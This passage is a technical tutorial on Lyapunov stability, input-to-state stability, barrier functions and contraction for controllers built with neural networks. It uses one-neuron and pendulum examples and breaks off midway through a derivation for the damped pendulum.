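# Lyapunov Stability of Learning Systems: Proving Bounded Behaviour under Perturbation

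## What Lyapunov stability means

A resting point of a system that changes over time is Lyapunov stable if every motion that starts close enough to it stays close to it forever. A pendulum hanging straight down is stable because a light push produces only a small swing, but a pendulum balanced upright is unstable because even the lightest push makes it fall. The usual way to prove stability is to find a quantity that depends on the system's current state, is smallest at the resting point and never rises while the system moves. This avoids having to solve the equations of motion.

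The definition and the method come from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who defended his thesis on the stability of motion at Kharkov in 1892. Course material from Brown University explains that earlier writers often misunderstood one another, because a motion can be stable in one sense and unstable in another. Lyapunov compared an "undisturbed motion" with the "disturbed motions" that start near it. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, takes the undisturbed motion to be a resting point for simplicity.

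Western engineers took up the theory around 1960. Kalman and Bertram (1960) explained Lyapunov's "second method" in a self-contained paper, with applications from linear systems to relay servos, and wrote a companion paper on discrete-time systems. Five books in English covered the theory in the 1960s. Kellett is tempted to credit Sputnik and the space race for the rush of translations from Russian, but he adds that such stories are rarely simple.

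Lyapunov theory has a new use in machine learning, because training a controller does not produce a proof of how it will behave. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of methods that lists the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". In this kind of learning, a program improves a controller by trial and error, without a model of the system being controlled.

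### State, policy and closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the rule of motion, determines what the system does next. For a pendulum, the list has two entries, the angle and the rate at which the angle changes. The angle alone is not enough, since a pendulum swinging through the vertical will keep moving and one at rest there will not.

In discrete time the rule is x(k+1) = f(x(k)), where k counts steps. In continuous time it is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x. According to Schoellig and colleagues, work on learned controllers mostly uses the discrete form. An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in if nothing disturbs it, which means f(x) = x in discrete time and f(x) = 0 in continuous time. Authors usually shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at zero.

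A policy, or controller, is a rule u = π(x) that maps the state x to an action u. The plant is the system the policy acts on, and its state evolves as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). Substituting the policy for u gives the closed loop, x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))), which has no free input. Stability is a property of the closed loop, not of the policy alone, so a policy that stabilizes one robot arm may fail on an arm twice as heavy.

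The policy is often a neural network, which is a function made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a fixed function to each result. Training adjusts the weights and constants. A ReLU unit is an element of such a network whose fixed function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A system with one state and one neuron can illustrate most of what follows. The plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). It is unstable when u = 0, because any displacement grows by a fifth at each step, or about sixfold in ten steps. The policy is a single neuron, u = −tanh x. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that is close to x near zero and levels off at +1 and −1. The closed loop is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh x(k), with an equilibrium at zero.

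### The definitions

The equilibrium at zero is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(k)‖ < ε for all k ≥ 0, where ‖x‖ is the distance of the state from zero. The continuous-time definition is the same with t in place of k. We choose the tolerance ε first, as small as we like, and must then find a starting distance δ that keeps the state within that tolerance forever. Finding a δ for only one ε does not prove stability.

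If the rule of motion changes with time, δ may also depend on the starting time, so there are several versions of the definition. Kellett reports a theorem by the mathematician José Luis Massera that these versions are equivalent when the rule is fixed.

The state can circle a stable equilibrium at a small distance for ever, as a frictionless pendulum's does. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories from some neighbourhood also converge to it. It is exponentially stable if they converge at a guaranteed rate, meaning that constants M ≥ 1 and a between 0 and 1 exist such that ‖x(k)‖ ≤ M·aᵏ·‖x(0)‖ for nearby starts. In the one-neuron loop, each step multiplies x by 1.2 − tanh(x)/x. For |x| ≤ 1 this factor is at most 0.4384, so a = 0.44 works there with M = 1. For |x| ≤ 4.9 the same calculation gives only a = 0.996. A claim of exponential stability can therefore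 mean little unless it states the region and rate.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Global asymptotic stability means that the equilibrium is stable and this region is the whole state space. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) points out that such an equilibrium must be the only one, because a system that starts at a second equilibrium stays there rather than converging to the first.

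All these definitions concern one displacement at the start. Disturbances that go on acting call for a further notion, input-to-state stability.

### Bounded is not stable, and neither is convergent

A system whose trajectories all stay within finite bounds is Lagrange stable, which people easily mistake for the stronger property of Lyapunov stability. Consider x(k+1) = 2 tanh x(k), which is also a one-neuron loop. After the first step, |x| never exceeds 2, but near zero each step roughly doubles x. A trajectory that starts at 0.001 passes 1 on the eleventh step and settles near 1.915, and a smaller positive start only takes longer. For ε = 1, therefore, no δ exists, and zero is unstable even though every trajectory is bounded. *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026) contains a similar case with equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Together these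 points attract every trajectory, but the set they form is not Lyapunov stable because the equilibrium at 0 is unstable.

That loop may be enough for an engineer who needs only the bound of 2, but the bound gives no information about behaviour near the equilibrium. Stability of an equilibrium also does not guarantee a bound on trajectories that start far from it, as the running example will show.

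Convergence without stability is harder to picture, and for two-dimensional systems Mureşan (2001), in *Global Attractivity Without Stability for Liénard Type Systems*, traces the first example to Krasovskii in 1953. The best-known one is Vinograd's, from 1957. Boisgérault (2022), in *Asymptotic Stability for Humans*, gives its equations:

ẋ₁ = [x₁²(x₂ − x₁) + x₂⁵] / D

ẋ₂ = x₂²(x₂ − 2x₁) / D

where D = (x₁² + x₂²)·[1 + (x₁² + x₂²)²], and the origin is an equilibrium.

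Every trajectory of this system tends to the origin. Now start a hair above it, at (0, h) with h tiny. There the second equation is very nearly ẋ₂ = x₂, so the height x₂ grows exponentially. The growth lasts until x₁, which rises too, overtakes half of x₂. Then the trajectory bends over and falls back to the origin. A rough numerical integration puts the far point of the loop about 0.9 from the origin. Shrinking h does not shrink the loop. It only delays it, so for a tolerance of 0.5 no δ exists. (One sometimes reads that such excursions can be arbitrarily large. In Vinograd's system they are large only relative to the start.)

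In Vinograd's example, trajectories converge to the equilibrium even though it is not stable, because those that start closer take longer to settle there and no common deadline holds for a whole neighbourhood. *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020) distinguishes a global attractor, which draws in all starting states by a common deadline and is Lyapunov stable, from a "weak attractor", which need not be stable. Vinograd's example is a weak attractor. Boisgérault similarly defines asymptotic stability by requiring a small ball of starting states to shrink onto the equilibrium as a whole, instead of each point converging in its own time, and he proves that this is equivalent to convergence plus stability. A test that checks only where trajectories end would not detect this lack of stability in a controller.

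### The direct theorem and its proof

Lyapunov's direct theorem lets us prove stability for all future times by checking an inequality over one step. Let D be a region around zero and f a continuous rule of motion. Let V be a continuous function with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D.

- If V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every x in D, zero is stable.
- If V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in D except zero, zero is asymptotically stable.

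The strict inequality is called the decrease condition. A V that passes either test is a Lyapunov function. In continuous time, the test applies to the rate of change of V along the motion, which for a smooth V is the gradient of V multiplied by f(x). The energy of a mechanical system is a good first guess for V, but V does not need to have a physical meaning.

The proof traps the trajectory in a sublevel set, the set of states at which V is below a given value.

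1. Fix a tolerance ε. Choose a radius r smaller than ε, small enough that the closed ball of radius r around zero lies in D.
2. Because f is continuous and f(0) = 0, a state near zero moves to a state near zero. So there is a smaller radius ρ such that one step from inside the ball of radius ρ always ends inside the ball of radius r.
3. Consider the ring of states between the two radii, edges included. V is continuous and positive on the ring, so it has a smallest value α > 0 there.
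4. Pick a number β between 0 and α, and let Ω be the set of states closer to zero than ρ with V(x) ≤ β. Take any state in Ω. By step 2 the next state is within r. V has not risen, so V is at most β at the next state, which therefore cannot lie in the ring. It must be closer to zero than ρ, and so it is in Ω again. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and the trajectory never leaves Ω.
5. Since V is continuous and V(0) = 0, some ball of radius δ around zero lies inside Ω. Every trajectory that starts in that ball stays within ρ, and hence within ε.

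Bof and colleagues give the argument with a single ball, which leaves a small gap, because in discrete time one step could jump out of the ball to a point farther away where V is low. The second radius rules this out. In continuous time the path has to cross the ring to get out, so one ball is enough. The lecture notes *Geometrical theory of dynamical systems* illustrate the continuous case with a picture of the motion crossing all the level curves of V in the same direction.

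The decrease condition also makes the trajectory converge to zero. V falls at every step and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set of states within ρ of zero where V is at least c. This set is closed and bounded and does not contain zero, so the continuous one-step drop V(x) − V(f(x)) is positive on it and has a smallest value γ > 0. V would then lose at least γ at each step and eventually turn negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and since V can approach zero inside the ball only if x does, x converges to zero.

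For a global result, the decrease condition must hold everywhere and V must grow without limit as ‖x‖ does. Without this growth, a sublevel set of V may be unbounded, so staying inside it would not guarantee that the state remains bounded.

A V that meets the theorem's conditions proves stability, but if one candidate fails, another might still meet them. Kellett recounts that by the end of the 1950s, mathematicians had mostly settled whether such a V always exists for differential equations. They showed that every asymptotically stable equilibrium of a system with a fixed rule has a Lyapunov function. Their constructions are of limited practical help because they typically build V by adding up some measure of distance along the system's future trajectories, which the method was meant to avoid computing. Linearisation near the equilibrium makes the search easier, as does LaSalle's principle,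 which allows a V that never rises but doesn't always fall.

### The one-neuron loop

We can test the system x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh x(k) with the candidate Lyapunov function V = x². By symmetry, we only need to consider x > 0. The next state is also positive because tanh x < x, so V falls exactly when 1.2x − tanh x < x, or tanh x > 0.2x. This holds for x below about 4.9995 and fails above it, because tanh x never exceeds 1 while 0.2x grows without limit.

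| x | next x | V now | V next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4384 | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 2.6049 | 9.000 | 6.786 |
| 4.9 | 4.8801 | 24.010 | 23.815 |
| 5.1 | 5.1201 | 26.010 | 26.215 |

Any interval x² ≤ c with c below about 24.995 is a sublevel set on which the decrease condition holds, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to zero. The system has two other equilibria, at ±4.9995, both unstable. Beyond them the state grows without bound: a trajectory that starts at 5.1 passes 8.8 after 20 steps and 152 after 40. The region of attraction is therefore the interval between −4.9995 and 4.9995, and in this case the sublevel sets of V = x² on which the decrease condition holds cover all of it.

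Saturation causes the runaway. The plant adds 0.2x at each step and the neuron can subtract at most 1, so past a displacement of about 5 the policy pushes in the right direction but with too little force. A start at 4.9 still converges, although it takes 21 steps to fall below 1. Tests with starts between −4 and 4 would all succeed, so they would not reveal the limit.

### Why a box is not a region of attraction

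In practice, a computer checks the decrease condition over a bounded region, usually a box with a range for each coordinate. This check alone does not prove that every trajectory starting in the box converges, because a trajectory can leave the box while V is still falling, and the condition has not been checked outside it. The one-neuron loop does not show this problem because, in one dimension with V = x², a box centred on zero is a sublevel set, so a trajectory cannot leave it while V is falling.

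A state can leave the box even when the decrease condition holds throughout it, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the box be the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and let the rule inside it rotate the state clockwise by 45 degrees about zero and shrink its distance from zero by 5%. With V = x₁² + x₂², the decrease condition holds on the whole square, because each step reduces V by almost 10%. Yet the start (0.9, 0.9) moves to about (1.21, 0), outside the square, while V falls from 1.62 to 1.46. If the rule outside the square doubles x₁ at every step, the state never returns. States that start with V below 1 never leave the square, because they form a disc that fits inside it and each step maps that disc into itself.

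The set to use is therefore a sublevel set that fits inside the checked region. *LyZNet* (2024), which describes a software tool for learning and verifying Lyapunov functions, states this requirement in slightly different terms. It uses "domain of attraction" for the full set of starting points that converge, and "region of attraction" for any part of that set that is forward-invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting in it leaves. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) makes the requirement an explicit check for continuous time. Besides the two usual conditions on the sublevel set, the verifying program must prove that the learned function exceeds the level c everywhere on the boundary of the region. A continuous path starting in the sublevel set could escape only through that boundary, where the function would have to be higher than it was at the start.

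A proof has to show more in discrete time than in continuous time, because a step can jump over the boundary. A neural network's sublevel sets can also have separate pieces, one inside the box and another outside, and the state can jump from the inner piece to the outer one while V decreases. Other Lyapunov functions can have disconnected sublevel sets too. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs an asymptotically stable system with a continuous Lyapunov function, none of whose sublevel sets is connected. A discrete-time proof must therefore show either that the next state also stays in the box or that the complete sublevel set, taken over all of space, lies inside it.

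For a quadratic function V = xᵀPx, with P a symmetric positive-definite matrix, the set of all states where V ≤ c is a solid ellipsoid. It fits in the box |xᵢ| ≤ Rᵢ exactly when c is at most Rᵢ² divided by the i-th diagonal entry of P⁻¹, for every coordinate i. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) uses this bound to place an ellipsoid inside a box, then shows that V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step from any state in the ellipsoid. The next state is therefore also in the ellipsoid, and convergence follows by induction.

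The largest sublevel set that fits inside the box can be much smaller than the box. The disc in the example covers 79% of the square. In ten dimensions the corresponding ball fills about 0.25% of its cube, so if V is the squared distance, a decrease condition that holds on the whole cube certifies almost none of its volume. A V whose level sets follow the shape of the true region of attraction (the set of all starting points that converge) certifies more. *LyZNet* trains neural networks to find such a V, aiming to verify sublevel sets that come close to the full region.

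## Choosing the system, the perturbation and the property to prove

Lyapunov's theorem applies to a system that follows a fixed rule of motion after its starting state is displaced from equilibrium. Before using it on a system that learns, we have to decide which rule of motion to analyse and which disturbances to allow besides the initial displacement. We may also need to prove a property other than convergence to a point.

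### Which system

People use "learning system" to mean three different things. The first is a trained network with fixed weights, running in a closed loop with a plant, where the state is the plant's state. The second is the training process, whose state is the list of weights and whose equilibria are weights that a training update leaves unchanged. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes neural-network learning this way, as a dynamical system that updates its parameters in sequence. The third is a controller that keeps learning while it operates, whose state contains both the plant's state and the weights.

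A proof for one of these systems does not carry over to another. For example, if the one-neuron policy has a weight w, so that u = −tanh(wx), then near zero each step multiplies x by about 1.2 − w, and the closed loop is asymptotically stable for any fixed w between 0.2 and 2.2. If the training loss penalizes control effort so heavily that training settles at w = 0.1 from every nearby weight, the training process is asymptotically stable, but the controller it produces lets every displacement grow by at least 10% a step. Conversely, w = 1 stabilizes the plant even if the training run that found it was erratic. A proof for w = 1 no longer applies once the controller updates w in operation, because the updates could carry w past 2.2, where a small displacement overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side.

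Some designs combine several of these systems. For the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Vernade and colleagues train a high-level policy by reinforcement learning and add a low-level adaptive controller that keeps adjusting to changes in the joints. A proof that the joints follow their commands would not show that those commands make the robot run without falling.

### Which perturbation

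A brief push changes the state but not the dynamics, so it is equivalent to starting from a different initial state, which classical stability covers. A steady wind, or a motor that delivers slightly the wrong force, acts at every step. A model error is a third case, because the dynamics in the proof differ from the plant's.

For linear systems the distinction hardly matters. If the undisturbed system is asymptotically stable, bounded disturbances produce bounded states and fading disturbances produce fading states. Nonlinear systems can lose both properties, as Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, shows with one equation:

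ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)d

With d = 0 this is ẋ = −x, and every trajectory decays exponentially to zero. Suppose instead that d(t) = (2t + 2)^(−1/2), which starts at about 0.71 and fades to zero. Göksu points out in *MTM5135-Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the solution starting from x(0) = √2 is then x(t) = (2t + 2)^(1/2), which grows without bound. At time 49 the disturbance has fallen to 0.1 and the state has reached 10. At time 4,999 they are 0.01 and 100. Without the disturbance, the state would fall from √2 to below 0.01 within five units of time.

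Along this whole trajectory x·d equals 1, so the term x²d cancels −x exactly and the remaining d keeps pushing the state outward. A disturbance that does not fade is worse: with d = 1 throughout, a state that starts at zero reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time.

This equation comes out of an ordinary design method. The plant is ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u, and the designer picks u = −2x/(x² + 1) to cancel the nonlinearity, which leaves ẋ = −x. If the motor delivers u + d instead of u, the loop becomes Sontag's example. His remedy is to subtract a further x from the action:

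ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d

The cubic term outgrows x²d for large x whenever d is bounded. The state now settles at about 0.57 under the constant disturbance d = 1. Both controllers make zero globally asymptotically stable when d = 0, so an analysis without d gives no reason to prefer either.

Sontag reports a general theorem behind the repair. If the action enters the plant's equation linearly and some feedback makes zero globally asymptotically stable, then a redesigned feedback also makes the loop robust to errors in the action. However, the theorem allows actions of any size, and the one-neuron policy's actions cannot exceed 1 in magnitude.

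Sontag (2002), in *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property*, proves that if the disturbance fades to zero, every bounded trajectory within the undisturbed system's region of attraction converges to the equilibrium. A fading disturbance can therefore prevent convergence only by driving the state to infinity or out of that region. The missing condition in the example is a bound on the state.

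### Input-to-state stability

Input-to-state stability, which Sontag defined in 1989, supplies such a bound by limiting the state in terms of its start and the size of the disturbance. The definition uses comparison functions:

- A function of class K is continuous and strictly increasing, with value zero at zero. If it also grows without limit, it belongs to class K∞. So s² is in K∞, and arctan s is only in K.
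- A function β(r, k) of class KL is of class K in r for each fixed k, and falls to zero as k grows for each fixed r. An example is r·0.5ᵏ.

A system is input-to-state stable if there are a β of class KL and a γ of class K such that

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ(D)

for every step k, every start, and every disturbance whose size never exceeds D. The effect of the start fades with time, and what remains is a margin γ(D), the gain, which depends on the disturbance alone. With D = 0 the inequality reduces to global asymptotic stability. It sets a common deadline for all starts within a distance r, so it also excludes systems like Vinograd's.

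Linear systems need only a constant multiple of D as the gain, but the definition allows any increasing function. In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag argues that a notion of stability should survive a nonlinear change of variables. He starts from the linear estimate, changes variables in the state and the disturbance, and arrives at the inequality with β and γ. He also stresses that the definition requires only that these functions exist and doesn't limit their size. An engineer needs to know their values, because a gain that turns a disturbance of 0.1 into a displacement of 1,000 still satisfies the definition.

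The Lyapunov test needs one extra term. Schoellig and colleagues state it for discrete time: V must lie between two K∞ functions of ‖x‖ and satisfy

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −α(‖x(k)‖) + σ(‖d(k)‖)

with α of class K∞ and σ of class K. V may rise while the disturbance is large compared with the state, but it must fall once the state is large enough. In continuous time Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that the corresponding condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

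Input-to-state stability also lets us prove a system stable by analysing its parts. If one input-to-state stable system drives another, the pair is input-to-state stable. If the second system also acts back on the first, the proof also requires the combined gain around the loop to be small enough.

A weaker property is often enough. The lecture slides *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems* define a system as uniformly ultimately bounded with bound b if, for every starting distance a below some c, there is a time T after which the state stays within distance b of zero. T may depend on a but not on the starting time. The bound b is fixed and need not shrink when the disturbance does. The loop x(k+1) = 2 tanh x(k) is ultimately bounded with b = 2, although its equilibrium at zero is unstable.

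Designers sometimes accept ultimate boundedness in exchange for smoother control. The textbook *Systems and Control* describes how controllers that switch abruptly can excite high-frequency vibrations in the plant. Smoothing the switch prevents this, but the loop may then be ultimately bounded rather than asymptotically stable.

### The one-neuron loop with a disturbance

With a disturbance added, the running example becomes x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh x(k) + d(k), with |d(k)| ≤ D. This loop cannot be input-to-state stable in the full sense, because x grows without bound when it starts above 5, even without a disturbance. *Limits of Input-to-State Stability* (Colonius and Kliemann, 2002) uses a local version, which covers initial states in a neighbourhood and disturbances up to a given size.

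The function 1.2x − tanh x increases with x, so the worst disturbance pushes outward with magnitude D at every step. If |x(k)| ≤ s, then |x(k+1)| ≤ 1.2s − tanh s + D. This bound is smaller than s exactly when tanh s − 0.2s > D. Setting the two sides equal gives two values of s for each D, and the guarantee holds between them.

| Disturbance at most | Starts within | End within about |
| --- | --- | --- |
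| 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 3.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 1.63 | 1.27 |

With D = 0.3, a state that starts at 3 comes within 0.41 of zero after at most 15 steps and stays there. V = x² no longer falls everywhere. At x = 0.1, for example, a disturbance of 0.3 raises V from 0.01 to about 0.10. In the worst case, V falls only when |x| is between 0.40 and 3.49, which is enough to bring the state close to zero but not to zero itself.

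For |x| ≤ 1 we can write β and γ explicitly. The undisturbed step multiplies x by at most 0.44 there, so adding up the effects of past disturbances gives |x(k)| ≤ 0.44ᵏ·|x(0)| + 1.79D, valid for D up to 0.56. For D = 0.3 the last term is 0.54, while the exact value is 0.40, and easy proofs often overestimate by about this much.

For positive s, tanh s − 0.2s peaks at 0.6057, when s = 1.44. If the disturbance can exceed that value, no guarantee remains. Under a constant disturbance of 0.61, every start above about −8.05 diverges to plus infinity and every start below it to minus infinity. A state that starts at zero moves by only about 0.004 a step as it passes 1.44, so it stays near there for dozens of steps and could appear to have converged in a short test.

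In the table, the guarantee is lost when the region where trajectories end grows and the region of permitted starts shrinks until the two meet. Colonius and Kliemann, in *Attractors, Input-to-State Stability, and Control Sets*, connect the loss of an attractor under perturbation with this kind of merger, where the other region is a control set, roughly a region in which suitable disturbances can steer the state from any point to any other.

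Part of the limit comes from the actuator. No policy whose action is at most 1 in magnitude can resist a constant push of 0.3 from a start beyond 3.5, so the neuron's 3.49 is nearly the best possible. The neuron's tolerance of 0.606 is set by its own policy, not by the actuator. The policy u = −1.2x, cut off at ±1, responds more strongly near zero and tolerates disturbances up to about 0.83, though the range of starts it can handle narrows as D grows.

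### Errors in the model

Schoellig and colleagues combine the error of a learned model and the outside disturbances into one term and bound it. Suppose the plant in the running example really multiplies x by 1.25 rather than 1.2. The error acts like a disturbance d = 0.05x, which is at most 0.175 while |x| ≤ 3.49. That is less than 0.3, so the next state is also within 3.49, where the same error bound holds. By induction, the state stays in the interval and ends within about 0.40.

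The induction is necessary because a bound on model error usually holds only in the region where there is data. If the state left that region, the bound might no longer hold. The result is also pessimistic in this example because treating the error as an arbitrary disturbance ignores that it vanishes at the equilibrium. The true loop, x(k+1) = 1.25x(k) − tanh x(k), converges to zero whenever |x(0)| is below about 3.997.

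Sontag reports that a continuous-time system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a margin ρ of class K∞ such that it remains globally asymptotically stable under every disturbance of size at most ρ(‖x‖). The permitted error may be large far from the equilibrium but must shrink to zero at the equilibrium. A learned model that is even slightly wrong there fails this condition, and the most one can then expect is that the state ends near the intended point.

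The size of the error can also depend on the motion. For the Half-Cheetah, Vernade and colleagues approximate each joint by a damped spring and put all remaining nonlinear effects into a disturbance term. They call the model useful if that term is small, but it is likely to be larger in a fast run than in a slow one. If the disturbance is random and has no hard bound, the guarantee has to hold on average or with a stated probability.

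### When the target is a gait

A walking robot's intended motion is a cycle through a closed curve of states, none of which is an equilibrium. The definitions still work if we replace ‖x‖, the distance from zero, with the distance to the nearest point of a set A, which must be forward-invariant. Sontag names the distance to a desired periodic orbit as a quantity we can bound in terms of the disturbance, and Colonius and Kliemann state their local definition for sets from the start.

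In polar coordinates, the system ṙ = r(1 − r²), θ̇ = 1 has a cycle on the circle r = 1. The radius tends to 1 from every starting point except the origin, while the state keeps circling. The function V = (r² − 1)² is zero on the circle and positive elsewhere, and its rate of change is −4r²(r² − 1)². So V decreases everywhere except on the circle and at the origin, which is an unstable equilibrium.

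Two states on opposite sides of this circle stay a distance of 2 apart forever. Similarly, a walking robot can recover its gait after a push but remain half a stride ahead of where it would have been. An attempt to prove that it returns to its original timing would fail, even though the controller works. Engineers often avoid the problem by recording the state once per stride, for instance each time the left foot lands. The cycle then becomes an equilibrium of the map from one stride to the next.

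A persistent disturbance is another reason to prove stability for a set rather than a point. In the running example with D = 0.3, the interval from about −0.40 to 0.40 is forward-invariant and attracts every trajectory that starts within 3.49, but no single point in the interval has both properties.

### Bounded is not safe

A stable equilibrium can be undesirable. A correct proof could show that a policy is asymptotically stable even if the policy always settles a delivery drone in the middle of a road.

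A system can also pass through a bad state on its way to a good equilibrium. Take the earlier rule that turns the state clockwise by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 5%, and suppose a wall fills the region where x₂ is below −0.7. From (0.9, 0) the state moves to about (0.60, −0.60) and then to about (0, −0.81), which is inside the wall, even though V = x₁² + x₂² falls at both steps.

Checking that the present state is allowed is also not enough. Suppose the state of the one-neuron plant must stay within 10 and the action is at most 1. A state of 6 is allowed, but no policy can keep it from passing 10 by the ninth step. Schoellig and colleagues therefore consider a system safe if it starts in a forward-invariant set that contains no forbidden state.

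A barrier function proves that a set is forward-invariant. It is a function b that is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. In discrete time Schoellig and colleagues require

b(x(k+1)) − b(x(k)) ≥ −α(b(x(k)))

where α is of class K and α(r) ≤ r. The value of b may fall, but never by more than its present amount, so it cannot become negative. In the example with the wall, b = 0.49 − x₁² − x₂² works. Its safe set is the disc of radius 0.7, which lies clear of the wall and which each step maps into itself.

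That b is a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed, but barrier functions do not need an equilibrium. For x(k+1) = 2 tanh x(k), the function b = 4 − x² proves that the state never leaves the interval from −2 to 2, even though zero is unstable. However, a barrier proof does not guarantee progress, since a robot that freezes one step short of its goal still satisfies the barrier condition.

A barrier function can also be used during operation, in a safety filter that changes a policy's proposed action as little as possible so that the barrier condition holds at the next step. The proof then covers the policy and the filter together, not the policy alone. An older approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the largest safe set under the assumed dynamics, but according to Schoellig and colleagues the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier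 function requires less computation but usually certifies only part of that set.

### Contraction

A certificate is a function whose checked properties prove a claim about a system. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, names Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics as the three common certificates for control. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other. In the simplest form of contraction, there is a number q below 1 such that one step takes any two states x and y in a forward-invariant region to states at most q·‖x − y‖ apart. A contraction metric replaces the ordinary distance with one that varies with the state, which can make the condition hold over a larger region.

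In the running example the distance between two nearby states changes by a factor of 0.2 + tanh²x, the slope of the rule. The slope is below 1 only for |x| < 1.44, so with the ordinary distance contraction covers far less than the region of attraction. Two trajectories that start at 3.0 and 3.1 are 0.119 apart after one step, although both eventually reach zero. (The number 1.44 also marked the disturbance limit, and for the same reason: it is where the slope equals 1.)

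The stronger requirement does not refer to an equilibrium, so it is useful when the target moves or the equilibrium is not known in advance. It also bounds how far a disturbed trajectory can drift from an undisturbed one. On |x| ≤ 1 the slope is at most about 0.78, so a disturbance of at most 0.1 can separate two trajectories with the same start by no more than 0.1/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.45. Schoellig and colleagues discuss a closely related property, incremental stability, as a way to compare a model's trajectories with those of a system it does not match exactly.

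Contraction is the wrong property to prove for a free-running gait. Two states on the circle r = 1 never get closer to each other, so no contraction proof can cover the whole cycle, even though trajectories from every starting point except the centre converge to it.

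## Checking stability by linearisation and convex optimisation

If we know the rule of motion f, the stability test that needs the least computation replaces f near the equilibrium with a linear rule. The entry in row i and column j of the linear rule's matrix A is the partial derivative of the i-th component of f with respect to xⱼ, evaluated at the equilibrium. Near zero the system nearly follows ẋ = Ax, or x(k+1) = Ax(k) in discrete time, with an error that shrinks faster than the displacement does.

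### The eigenvalue test

An eigenvalue of A is a number λ, possibly complex, such that Av = λv for some nonzero vector v. In the linear system, a displacement along v is multiplied by e^(λt) after time t in continuous time, or by λᵏ after k steps in discrete time. The eigenvalues therefore determine whether small displacements decay to zero.

| | Asymptotically stable | Unstable | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
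| Continuous time | every real part is negative | some real part is positive | the largest real part is exactly 0 |
| Discrete time | every magnitude is below 1 | some magnitude is above 1 | the largest magnitude is exactly 1 |

The first two conclusions also hold for the nonlinear system, but only near the equilibrium. For the one-neuron loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh x(k), the only eigenvalue is the slope at zero, 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the loop is asymptotically stable there. This one-line calculation doesn't reveal that the loop diverges if it starts with |x| > 4.9995.

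In the third column, the outcome depends on terms that linearisation discards. With the weighted neuron u = −tanh(wx), the eigenvalue is 1.2 − w. At w = 0.2 it equals 1, and the next state is about x + 0.0027x³, so the state slowly moves away from zero and zero is unstable. At w = 2.2 it equals −1, and the next state is about −x + 3.55x³. The state then alternates in sign and slowly shrinks towards zero, so zero is asymptotically stable, but a state that starts at 0.1 is still about 0.004 from zero after 10,000 steps. Convergence is typically slow in such cases. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, recall that a polynomial system converges exponentially near its equilibrium only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

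The test also requires f to be differentiable at the equilibrium. Setting all of a network's biases to zero is an easy way to make its output zero there, but in a ReLU network this puts the kinks of the first-layer units exactly at the equilibrium, so the matrix A usually does not exist.

### The Lyapunov equation

For a linear system, a quadratic function V = xᵀPx is always enough to prove asymptotic stability, and we can compute P directly. Along ẋ = Ax, V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. We pick any symmetric positive-definite matrix Q, such as the identity, and solve

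AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. In discrete time the equation is AᵀPA − P = −Q. Both are ordinary linear equations in the entries of P. If a solution exists and is positive definite, V is a Lyapunov function. Otherwise the linear system is not asymptotically stable. According to Ahmadi and Parrilo, the work grows only as the cube of the number of states.

Solving the Lyapunov equation is more informative than computing the eigenvalues, because it gives us a function V that we can evaluate on the nonlinear system to find how far from the equilibrium V keeps decreasing.

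### How large a region: the damped pendulum

A pendulum with friction, in units that make every constant equal to 1, obeys θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −sin θ − ω, where θ is the angle from hanging and ω its rate of change. Near the bottom sin θ is close to θ, so A = [[0, 1], [−1, −1]], written row by row. Its eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i, which means a swing that dies out. With Q the identity, the Lyapunov equation gives P = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], or

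V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω².

For the linear system, V falls at the rate θ² + ω². For the true pendulum, we must also account for the remainder r = θ − sin θ, whose size is at most |θ|³/6.

1. Differentiating V along the true motion gives V̇ = −(θ² + ω²) + (θ + 2ω)r.
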